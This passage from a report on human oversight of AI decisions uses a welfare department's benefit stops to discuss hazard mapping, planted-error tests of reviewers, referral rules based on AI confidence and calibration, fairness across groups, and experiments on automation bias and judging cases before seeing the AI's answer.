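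The food rules also require the producer to work out which food a failed control may have affected, if monitoring was not continuous. Similarly, if a test in June shows that caseworkers are missing misread refunds, the department should reopen the stops they have confirmed since they last passed a test.

### Mapping who controls what

HACCP follows a product through a factory. System-safety methods instead map who controls what, and what information comes back to them. A widely used one is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapt for AI. It has four steps:

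1. Define the losses to avoid, such as a claimant being unable to pay the rent, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a wrong stop in the payment file.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process, and what feedback each controller receives.
3. Identify the control actions that could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each of them.

A caseworker with a "cancel" button may fail to cancel a wrong stop, cancel a correct one, or cancel a wrong one too late. She may be late because she mistakenly thinks the payment file closes on Thursday. If nobody tells her which claimants missed their money, she may go on believing this for months.

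STPA works backwards from harm, unlike the list of steps at the start of this section. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes it as labour-intensive, dependent on experts and mainly used for safety-critical systems such as aviation. A small benefits office would probably find the list easier to manage.

The diagram can also include influences that an official flow chart would leave out. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that hazard analysis has to cover the informal institutional environment as well as the formal one. In Poland's system for sorting jobseekers, the informal environment would include the local managers who discouraged overrides.

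Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on image generators, an automated insulin controller and a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, and found that the main steps worked with some adaptation. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* applied it to Avola, the Dutch tool for benefits caseworkers, which uses legal rules written as software. Eight people from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society organisations helped map the system.

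The workshops revealed hazards that the researchers could not have identified from the city's public algorithm register alone, including wrongful denial of benefits, declining system performance and people being unable to contest a wrong decision. The register described the complaints procedure and the caseworkers' discretion, but this was not enough to show how these safeguards could fail. Ombudsmen handle disputes between residents and the city, so they see parts of the process that its managers may not.

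Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used STPA and two related methods to study a generic AI developer, based on published company policies, laws and research. They found four control actions, including pausing or restricting a system and reporting incidents, that nobody was named to carry out, though companies may have assigned these duties internally without saying so. They also found that delays in monitoring and intervention could make otherwise sound controls ineffective.

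### Testing the points on the map

These analyses can reveal gaps in a design, but finding out whether the person at a given point catches mistakes requires an experiment. Researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas have run such experiments on the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that automatically plans radiotherapy.

In *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019) mapped the planning of one cervical cancer treatment as 30 steps and found 68 possible failures with 113 causes. They scored each cause from 1 to 10 for likelihood, severity and the chance that it would go unnoticed, then multiplied the three scores.

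One of the failures was a physician not reviewing the plan thoroughly, which scored 3 × 10 × 10 = 300. Extra quality checks reduced the average score from 91 to 68 but left this failure's score unchanged. A map should therefore include human checks among the steps that can fail.

The scores were mostly expert estimates. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) tested three approval points by planting errors without warning the reviewers. At the first point, four trainee oncologists compared prescriptions with the forms that instruct the software, and caught 75% of the errors. Two of the four missed a form with the wrong lymph nodes selected for treatment, although an earlier expert analysis had scored this error's chance of going unnoticed at only 2 out of 10. After the team redesigned the form, five new trainees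 caught every error.

At the second point, five radiation therapists checked CT scans. Four caught every error and responded correctly. The fifth pointed out every error aloud but was distracted and approved every scan.

At the third check, medical physicists reviewed the outlines of the area that the radiation would target. In the final version of the test, none of them noticed that an outline had slices missing. Nealon and colleagues stopped counting this approval as a safeguard and concluded that oncologists must check the outlines thoroughly before final approval. They did not test whether oncologists would catch the error. Only four or five people took part in each round, so the percentages are rough, but the department would be unwise to rely on this check when every reviewer missed the error.

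In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) asked five physicists to review 20 prostate cancer plans, five of which contained deliberately inserted errors. The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct prescription.

The five physicists did much worse with errors in the safety margin around the treatment target. Two missed all of these errors, while the other three caught them all but also wrongly flagged roughly 37%, 69% and 87% of the plans with correct margins. Margins are hard to measure by hand in three dimensions, and different programs draw them slightly differently.

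Court and colleagues propose preventing these errors when staff enter the data, with default margins and an alert when someone changes them. They have not yet tested how well this works, but the proposal follows the Codex principle of changing the process when no existing step can control the hazard.

### A completed map for the welfare payment

The welfare department can now specify its oversight points. In this version, every recommended stop goes to a caseworker, though a department could instead use a rule to select which cases to send.

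| Point | Trigger | Named role | Evidence | Powers | Time limit | Next level | How to undo the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record check | New records arrive | Data officer | Matching report and 50 sample files | Hold the AI run | Week 1, Monday noon | Head of data | Import the records again |
| Message check | Messages start going out | Contact officer | Bounce rate and sample messages | Pause the batch | Week 1, Tuesday, 5 p.m. | Entitlement team leader | Resend and allow more time to reply |
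| Stop decision | AI recommends a stop | Caseworker | AI's reason, bank statement and claimant's reply | Confirm, cancel or hold the stop | Week 2, Wednesday, 5 p.m.; otherwise the payment continues | Entitlement team leader | Cancel the stop before the file closes |
| Second check | Caseworker confirms a stop | Senior caseworker | The same file | Cancel a pending stop | Week 2, Thursday, 5 p.m. | Entitlement team leader | Not possible, because no stop is still pending |
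| Appeal | Claimant reports missing money | Appeals officer new to the case | Full file and any new documents | Restore the benefit and order a same-day payment | One working day | Head of appeals | Pay the missing money and any late-rent charges |
| Pattern review | Every Monday | Data analyst | Stops, cancellations and appeals by type of deposit and claimant group | Suspend stops based on one type of deposit | Same day | Head of service | Reopen similar cases and repay claimants |
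| Legal review | Complaint of unlawful treatment, or every three months | Compliance officer | Complaints and pattern reviews | Halt the AI | Five working days | Chief executive | Reopen affected cases and repay claimants |

The pattern review is part of Gaube and colleagues' systemic layer, and the legal review is part of their compliance layer. A working version would also list a person and a deputy for each role.

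In the second check, a senior caseworker re-reads every confirmed stop with all the evidence, but this can happen too late to prevent a missed payment. Suppose the first caseworker wrongly confirms a stop on Wednesday afternoon, and the payment file closes at 6 p.m. On Thursday the senior caseworker opens the bank statement, recognises the tax refund and clicks "cancel". The case record changes, but the bank already has the file, so the claimant gets no money on Friday.

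The department would log this as a caught error. But in the formula for errors prevented, u, the share of corrections that arrive in time, is zero, so the senior caseworker would prevent nothing even with a perfect catch rate, d. The department could fix this by moving the caseworker's deadline to Tuesday and the second check to Wednesday afternoon, or by letting the senior caseworker order a same-day payment, as the appeals officer can.

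A map can also go out of date. The Codex tells food producers to compare their flow diagram with the actual work at all stages and hours of operation, and to review their controls after any significant change. The department could make the same comparison by following a few real files from the first import to payday. If the bank moved its deadline to Tuesday evening, a caseworker who cancelled a stop on Wednesday would be too late, even though her instructions had not changed.

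## Choosing which cases a person reviews

On the welfare department's map, every recommended stop goes to a caseworker. Reviewing 10,000 stops at ten minutes a file would take nearly 1,700 hours. A department without that much staff time needs a referral rule to decide which cases go from the AI to a person. The rule determines q, the share of the AI's errors that reach a reviewer.

### Five kinds of referral rule

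| Rule | Example | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | Caseworkers check all 10,000 stops | None at this stage, but hurried reviewers overlook more |
| High stakes | Any stop worth over €400 a month | Errors in smaller payments |
| AI unsure | Any stop the AI rates as less than 95% certain | Errors the AI makes with high confidence |
| Unfamiliar case | Any claimant whose records look unlike the training data | Errors in ordinary-looking cases |
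| Random sample | 3% of stops, chosen by lottery | About 97% of errors |

Errors are hardest to catch when the AI is confident. Suppose the AI is 99% certain that a tax refund is a salary, the payment is of average size, and the claimant's records look like thousands of others. Rules based on stakes, uncertainty or unfamiliarity would not select this case for review. A caseworker would see it only if the department reviewed every case or happened to draw this one in a random sample.

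The rule for unfamiliar cases also has a technical problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that common methods for detecting these cases measure the wrong thing. Many treat the AI's uncertainty as a sign that a case is unfamiliar, but the AI can also be uncertain about an ordinary case, such as a deposit that could be a gift or wages. Larger models and more data did not solve this. *OpenMix* (2023) found that popular methods for spotting unfamiliar cases can make it harder to spot mistakes on familiar ones.

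### The basic rule

Whether to refer a case depends on the reviewer as well as the AI. If the AI has a probability p of being wrong and an error would do harm C, the expected harm without review is p × C.

A review costs c. If the AI is wrong, the reviewer catches the error with probability d, the catch rate, so an expected harm of p × (1 − d) × C remains. If the AI is right, the reviewer wrongly overrides it with probability f, which does harm F. Referral is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the review plus the harm it adds:

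**p × d × C > c + (1 − p) × f × F**

Solving for p gives the limit above which the department should refer a case:

**p > (c + f × F) / (d × C + f × F)**

Suppose a wrongful stop does €5,000 of harm, a review costs €20, and caseworkers wrongly override 2% of correct stops, at €2,000 each. If caseworkers catch half the wrongful stops they review, a review is worthwhile when the chance that the stop is wrong is above about 2.4% (60 / 2,540). If they catch only a tenth, that chance must be above about 11% (60 / 540). Caseworkers who catch fewer errors should therefore review fewer cases, because their reviews still cost money and still overturn some correct stops.

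*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a simpler rule: refer a case when the AI's chance of being right is below 1 − c/C. Here that means referring whenever p is above 0.4%. But the rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. With caseworkers who catch half the errors, the correct limit is about six times as high. If only three-quarters of their corrections arrive in time, it rises to about 3.1%.

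The formula also combines stakes with uncertainty. If a wrongful stop would make a claimant lose her home, and the department values that harm at €50,000, it should refer the case when p is above 0.24%. A single confidence limit would be too strict for some cases and too lax for others. The same reasoning applies to single actions by AI agents, which a later section covers.

Suppose the department's 10,000 stops, 400 of them wrong, fall into four bands:

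| Chance that the AI is wrong | Stops | Wrong stops |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4% | 1,500 | 60 |
| 2% | 7,000 | 140 |

With a limit of 2.4%, the department refers 3,000 stops, which include 260 of the 400 errors. No caseworker sees the other 140, because the AI was confident when it made them. The AI is rarely wrong in the lowest band, but the band is so large that it contains more errors than any other.

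### From the reject option to learning to defer

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) showed that a pattern-recognition system that can reject cases does best by rejecting a case when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds a fixed limit. A lower limit means fewer errors but more rejections. Researchers call this the reject option, and *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) lists "selective classification" and "abstention" among its later names.

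Some organisations can't quantify how bad an error is. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two methods they can use instead. They can fix the share of cases the machine decides and minimise the errors among them, or they can set a maximum error rate and let the machine decide as many cases as possible. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) develops the second method for current AI systems. It uses experts' evaluations of the AI's answers to determine which answers the organisation can release without review.

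In breast screening, the cutoff for sending scans to a radiologist can affect how many cancers are found. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed letting an AI decide the scans it could classify with high confidence and referring the rest to a radiologist. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated a similar approach on 122,969 past Norwegian examinations, which an AI scored from 1 to 10 for suspicion of cancer. When two radiologists read only the examinations scoring 6 or more, the estimated detection rate was 0.60%, against 0.61% when they read everything, and the reading workload halved. When they read only those scoring 10, the estimated rate fell to 0.53%, or roughly 100 fewer cancers than when they read everything. These estimates come from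 past data, but a later section covers MASAI, a randomised trial that used AI scores to allocate radiologists' reading.

Chow's rule depends only on how likely the machine is to be wrong. A newer method, learning to defer, also accounts for how well the person would do. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces it to papers from 2018 and 2020. In the standard version, developers train the system on past cases that include the person's decision and the right answer, and the system learns to refer a case to the person when they are likely to do better.

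For example, the AI might decide 70% of self-employed claimants' cases correctly, and caseworkers only 60%. Learning to defer would leave those cases with the AI, even though it is quite unsure about them. If the AI were right in 90% of cases involving gifts from relatives and caseworkers in 98%, the system would refer those cases to caseworkers. The formula would therefore use separate values of d and f for each kind of case.

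Learning to defer requires many past decisions with known answers, and reviewers may become less accurate than they were in the training data. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this loss of accuracy and cites other recent work on reviewers' fatigue.

### Why confidence scores need calibration

The department usually has to estimate p from the AI's confidence. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the AI is right. Of all the stops an AI rates as 98% certain, 98 in 100 should be correct.

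Suppose the AI rates its stops over tax refunds as 99% certain but gets only 90% of them right. The department would take p to be 1% and not refer these cases to a person. Because p is actually 10%, it would lose an average net benefit of €194 per case.

An organisation can recalibrate an AI's scores by comparing them with the right answers to past cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) did this for a fact-checking experiment. It sorted the raw scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true.

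Newer models' confidence scores also need correction. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in 200 cases. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 16 percentage points for Claude and 21 for GPT-5.5.

Saka, who works for a legal AI company, also tuned a referral system on 1,000 of the court's cases. The changes included recalibrating the system, removing a faulty component and setting separate limits for the two possible outcomes. The share of would-be errors that the system sent to a person rose from 72.1% to 96.3%.

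That result is less impressive given how many cases the tuned system referred. It was wrong on 3.2% of the cases it decided itself, and these errors made up 0.5% of all cases, which implies that it decided only about 16% of cases and referred the rest. By the same arithmetic, the untuned system referred about 73% of cases, so it caught no more errors than a random selection of the same size would have.

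Some organisations let a language model decide when to ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, and found them overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and test condition. The models also differed widely in the level of accuracy at which they were as likely to act as to refer the case to a person, which was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for GPT-5-nano.

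When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini to treat a wrong answer as four times as bad as a referral, and let it reason for longer, the share of its referral decisions that were correct rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. But the prompts also gave the model an estimate of accuracy for each case. A small model they trained to apply this rule made almost no mistakes when it had the estimate, but its accuracy fell to about 84% without it. A welfare department would rarely have such an estimate unless it had measured the AI's accuracy on similar cases.

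Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, instead trained a second model to predict when a language model's content moderation decisions were wrong. Its inputs included the probabilities behind the language model's answer and the confidence the language model reported. The second model gave better trade-offs between accuracy and cost than existing measures of uncertainty, though most of the team work for a moderation company. Asking the language model to reason step by step inflated its confidence and made calibration worse.

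The system also separates cases that lack evidence from cases where the policy is unclear. In the welfare office, a caseworker can ask for a better copy of a blurred bank statement. But if no rule specifies whether money from a crowdfunding appeal counts as income, different caseworkers may decide such cases inconsistently, so someone needs to write a rule.

### Tests of referral by confidence

Agarwal and colleagues directly tested whether referral by confidence works with real people. In the main stage, 2,000 online participants each judged whether 40 statements were true, under five arrangements. Some arrangements automatically used the AI's answer when it was confident.

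| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without the AI | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's score every time | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its score | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its score | 74.9% |

Having people decide every case was worse than using the AI alone, even though they could see its score. Referring only the uncertain cases to people was better than both. In an earlier stage of the experiment, people were right about 62% of the time when the AI gave a statement even odds of being true. When the AI was confident, they would have done better by following it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds.

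Reviewers add less when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would reduce the share of statements worth referring from 45.5% to 13.9%. The accuracy gain from referral, compared with using the AI alone, would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people judged every statement after seeing Sol's score, accuracy would drop from 86.4% to 83.0%. These projections assume that people would respond to Sol's scores as they did to GPT-4o's. The participants were amateurs, and the experiment treated all errors as equally harmful, so the results don't show that a welfare office should review only 14% of its stops.

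*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found an even smaller benefit. The study compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 members of the public on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time. Using calibrated confidence to decide which questions to refer to people raised this to only 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably.

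The AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying those questions. On the deception tasks, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a study of 23 expert players of a question-answering game. When the experts and their AI partners disagreed, the AI's reported confidence was close to useless for telling who was right.

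Calibration alone isn't enough to decide which cases a person should review. If an AI rated every stop as 96% certain and 96% of its stops were correct, it would be perfectly calibrated, but every stop would have the same score, so the scores couldn't help a reviewer choose between them.

People may also struggle with the same cases as the AI. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people working without help. If a bank statement is ambiguous, the AI's low confidence may be justified, but the caseworker may be no better at working out the truth.

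### When referrals exceed reviewers' hours

Suppose the welfare department's rule refers 3,000 stops, but its caseworkers have only 250 hours. At ten minutes a file, that is enough for 1,500. The department could rush all 3,000 in five minutes each, or review only the two riskiest bands properly. If rushing cuts the catch rate from 50% to 10%, the results are very different:

| Response | Errors caught | Wrongful overrides | Net benefit |
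|---|---|---|---|
| Hire enough staff to review all 3,000 properly | 130 | 55 | €480,000 |
| Review the 1,500 riskiest properly | 100 | 26 | €418,000 |
| Rush all 3,000 | 26 | 55 | −€10,000 |

The net benefit is the harm prevented minus the harm from wrongful overrides and the cost of the reviews. Rushing the reviews does slightly more harm than having none. The drop in the catch rate is an invented figure, so a department would need to measure its own by planting errors at different workloads.

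Letting cases wait doesn't work for long. If 3,000 more arrive each pay period and caseworkers can review only 1,500, the queue grows by 1,500 every time. If caseworkers must approve each decision to stop payments, the department keeps paying people who no longer qualify while their cases wait. If caseworkers can only veto those decisions, payments in the queued cases stop without review.

A department with fixed hours for review should therefore rank cases by the expected benefit of reviewing them and work down the list. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) applies a version of this to medical records, where a language model identifies which round of treatment a patient was on. Clinicians review the least certain patients first. The confidence scores are based on how clinicians resolved similar cases,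 so they become more precise as the review goes on. This left fewer errors than reviewing the same number of randomly chosen patients.

### How referral can widen gaps between groups

AI systems often have less data on small groups and are therefore less certain about them. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that if lenders sent uncertain loan applications to manual review, applicants from under-represented groups would be reviewed more often, wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they got. The paper argues that this could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, even though the same uncertainty limit applies to everyone.

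Extra review can benefit claimants. If a welfare department keeps paying them until a caseworker confirms that payments should stop, they lose no money during the delay, and a group whose cases are referred more often gets more protection from the AI's errors.

A group can also get too few referrals, because scores that are calibrated overall may be badly calibrated within groups, as *Unequal Uncertainty* points out. Suppose the AI reports a 2% chance of error for each of 1,000 stops. The true rate is 1% for the 900 claimants with regular salaries and 11% for the 100 seasonal workers, which makes 9 + 11 = 20 errors, or 2% overall. If the department referred only cases above 2.4%, it would refer nobody, although the seasonal workers have 11 times the other claimants' risk of a wrongful stop.

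Average accuracy can hide differences between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model decide only the cases it was confident about generally improved average accuracy but could widen the accuracy gap between groups. This approach worked better when the model started out equally accurate for every group. Evidence on current systems is limited. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that existing medical imaging benchmarks test fairness separately from the referral of cases to people.

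Referral rates can differ between groups without the system being unfair. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied a system that predicts how students will answer maths questions and abstains when unsure. The system abstained on 19–22% of predictions for every gender group, but the rate rose from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones, probably because older students get harder questions. A department should therefore also compare how often the AI is wrong about each group in the cases it doesn't refer.

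### Random audit samples

The department can't make that comparison if caseworkers only see referred cases, because it then learns the right answer only for those. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines a similar problem, where the true outcome is known only for people the system accepts. A lender, for example, finds out whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. Measuring gaps between groups only among accepted people can give a misleading picture of the whole population.

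A random sample of the cases not referred to a person fills this gap. Suppose the department audits 300 of the 7,000 stops in its most confident band and finds six errors. Its best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. That is too wide to show whether the band's error rate is below the 2.4% limit, so the department would need a larger sample or several months of results. If it found no errors in 300 cases, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was below about 1%.

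Auditors also need to check more carefully than ordinary reviewers. If they caught only half the errors, they would find three instead of six and estimate the error rate at 1%. The department could have two people check each file separately and contact the claimant. It should also draw extra cases from small groups, since a sample of 300 might include only 30 seasonal workers. It should then adjust for the extra cases when it calculates the overall error rate.

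An audit can improve the referral rule. If it shows that one in ten of the AI's high-confidence decisions to stop payments over a one-off deposit is wrong, the department can send every decision to stop payments for that reason to a caseworker, regardless of the AI's confidence level.

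## What the reviewer is shown

When a stop reaches a caseworker, the information on her screen affects both the catch rate and how many correct stops she overturns.

A case screen can include six kinds of information:

| Item | Welfare example | How it could raise the catch rate | How it could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | Full bank statement | The caseworker can see what the AI misread | The line that matters is easy to miss in a long file |
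| AI's output | "Stop payment" | It points her to a possible problem | She looks for reasons to agree |
| AI's confidence | "92% certain" | A low figure prompts a closer look | A high figure discourages one |
| Explanation | "New salary of €1,900 in May" | It gives her a claim to check | A fluent but wrong reason persuades her |
| Known weak spots | "Often misreads tax refunds" | She checks for the likeliest mistake | She worries less about mistakes missing from the list |
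| Independent evidence | Letter from the tax office | It can contradict the AI | It takes time to collect and read |

The original record is the most basic item, because a caseworker who sees only the AI's summary can't tell when the summary is wrong. But reviewers who have the record can still follow the AI when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

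Evidence that contradicts the AI can also fail to change a reviewer's mind. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports two experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, in which an AI labelled patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment for an invented disease. In the first, the treatment worked equally well for both groups, but doctors who saw the results rated it as more effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive. In the second, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but doctors still made the same mistake.

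One possible remedy is to hide the AI's output until the reviewer has judged the case. This is a form of cognitive forcing, or designing a task so that people must think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

### Judging heart sounds with a failing AI

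Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether making their own judgment first helps people cope with an AI that has started to fail. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that had supposedly been 96% accurate in validation.

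The researchers had scripted the AI's answers to be correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the AI's answer and could listen again and change their own.

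Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy there equals the catch rate. Participants who judged first caught 52% of the errors, while those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%.

The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the estimate of the gap in the last block is imprecise. With 24 people in each group and widely spread scores, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 27 percentage points. The experiment gives no sign that judging first helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

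The participants who judged first gave an answer before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of these first answers stayed about the same throughout the experiment. In the last three blocks, participants' final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so some of them must have changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Participants also lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine. An accuracy figure on a case screen could have the same effect if it was measured before the AI started to fail.

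Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the figure rose to 37.5%.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do at least as well as the person alone. In the first block, participants failed the first standard, because they were 81% accurate with an AI that was 90% accurate. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than unassisted people, so they failed the second.

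The first standard suits a welfare department that would otherwise let the AI stop payments by itself, and the second suits a department whose caseworkers would otherwise decide without the AI.

The experiment tested participants in a quiet room on one small part of a diagnosis, without a patient or other clinical information. The AI's accuracy always fell in the same order, so the order may have affected the results. The last block combined an AI that was always wrong with mismatched pictures, so it is unclear which affected people more. Over a third of the participants were students, although experience made no difference to the results. A real fault might be subtler, and would probably be harder to notice on a busy ward.

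### Other tests of judging first

In an experiment with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, judging a scenario before seeing the AI's recommendation made participants less susceptible to misleading advice (Yan, 2026, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*). They chose a teaching plan, and a reason for it, in 12 classroom scenarios. In one, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed the work. The misleading AI recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and suggested calling on students at random.

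When the AI's recommendation was misleading, trainees who made their own judgment before seeing it got both the plan and the reason right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for trainees who saw the recommendation first. Those who judged first copied the recommendation in full less often (25.8% compared with 46.8%) and did about as well as a group that had no AI. They still changed a correct answer to a wrong one in about a tenth of these cases.

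Half of the recommendations in Yan's experiment were misleading, a far higher share than in most offices. When the recommendation was right, trainees who judged first scored one percentage point lower (65.2% against 66.2%), which could easily be due to chance. But if the difference is real, judging first would cause more errors than it prevented at the welfare department, where 96% of the AI's stops are correct. In every 1,000 stops, it would prevent about 6.5 errors on the 40 wrong stops and add about 9.6 on the 960 correct ones.

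Using the earlier invented costs of €5,000 for a wrongful stop and €2,000 for a wrongful override, the department would still gain about €13,000 per 1,000 stops, before paying for the extra time. That gain would disappear if reviewers wrongly overrode only slightly more correct decisions, and Yan's experiment was too small to rule this out.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) found no clear overall difference between showing physicians the AI's opinion before they judged a case and showing it afterward. Seventy physicians worked on written medical cases with an assistant based on GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who judged first scored 82% after seeing it. Physicians without AI scored 75%. On final diagnoses and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points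 higher than those who judged first. The researchers had not planted errors and the AI averaged 87% alone, so physicians had less to gain from resisting it than Yan's trainees did.

This trial also found that physicians' answers could influence the AI's. In the arm where physicians judged first, they pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen the physician's answers. To keep the two opinions independent, the welfare department's software should save the AI's recommendation before the caseworker enters her own, and show it to her afterwards.

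Another option is to show the AI's output only when it disagrees with the reviewer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tried this with 86 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same as when people saw the AI's answer from the start. Their figures imply that the wrongful override rate fell from about 6.0% to 4.3%, but the catch rate also fell, from about 72% to 62%.

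The catch rate fell because people and the AI sometimes made the same mistake. In about a quarter of the cases the AI got wrong, the person's first answer was also wrong, so the two answers matched and the person had no reason to look again. A caseworker who mistakes a tax refund for a salary would get no warning from an AI that has made the same mistake. Kokje and colleagues also let people decide when to see the AI's answer, but this did not improve overall accuracy either.

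*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that, in earlier research, users often found the versions of cognitive forcing that most reduced overreliance frustrating or cumbersome.

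Patients seem to prefer that doctors form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor in the scenario did this. This result measures what patients think of the procedure, not whether it catches more errors.

### A warning about the particular case

Reviewers can also get a nudge, a cue that steers their attention but leaves the decision to them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

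The nudge showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for the particular recommendation. The rating, displayed as a number and a traffic light, was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

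The trial tested both parts together, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed. That result is a score for reasoning across all six cases, not the share of errors reviewers caught. The rating would help less if the three other models made the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

The studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| Study | Task | Share of AI answers that were wrong | Preparation | Result |
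|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | Classify heart sounds | 10%, rising to 100% | Practice trial and a claim of 96% accuracy | Judging first did not help |
| Yan | Choose a teaching plan and a reason | 50% | Six scenarios without AI | Judging first helped when the AI was wrong |
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnose written cases | No planted errors | Live demonstration | No clear overall difference |
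| Kokje and colleagues | Match faces | 7.5% | Practice trials | No clear overall difference |
| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnose written cases | 50% | At least ten hours of training on language models | The nudge helped |

The task may matter most. Yan's trainees had to choose a reason as well as an answer, and could compare the AI's reason with the facts in the scenario. Someone who thinks she heard a heart murmur has less evidence to cite when the AI disagrees. Reviewing a welfare file is closer to Yan's task because the caseworker can cite a line on a bank statement. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

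The warnings also differed in timing and content. Schlicker's participants learned the AI's supposed accuracy once, at the start, and this information soon became false. The nudge included a warning about the recommendation the physician was considering at that moment.

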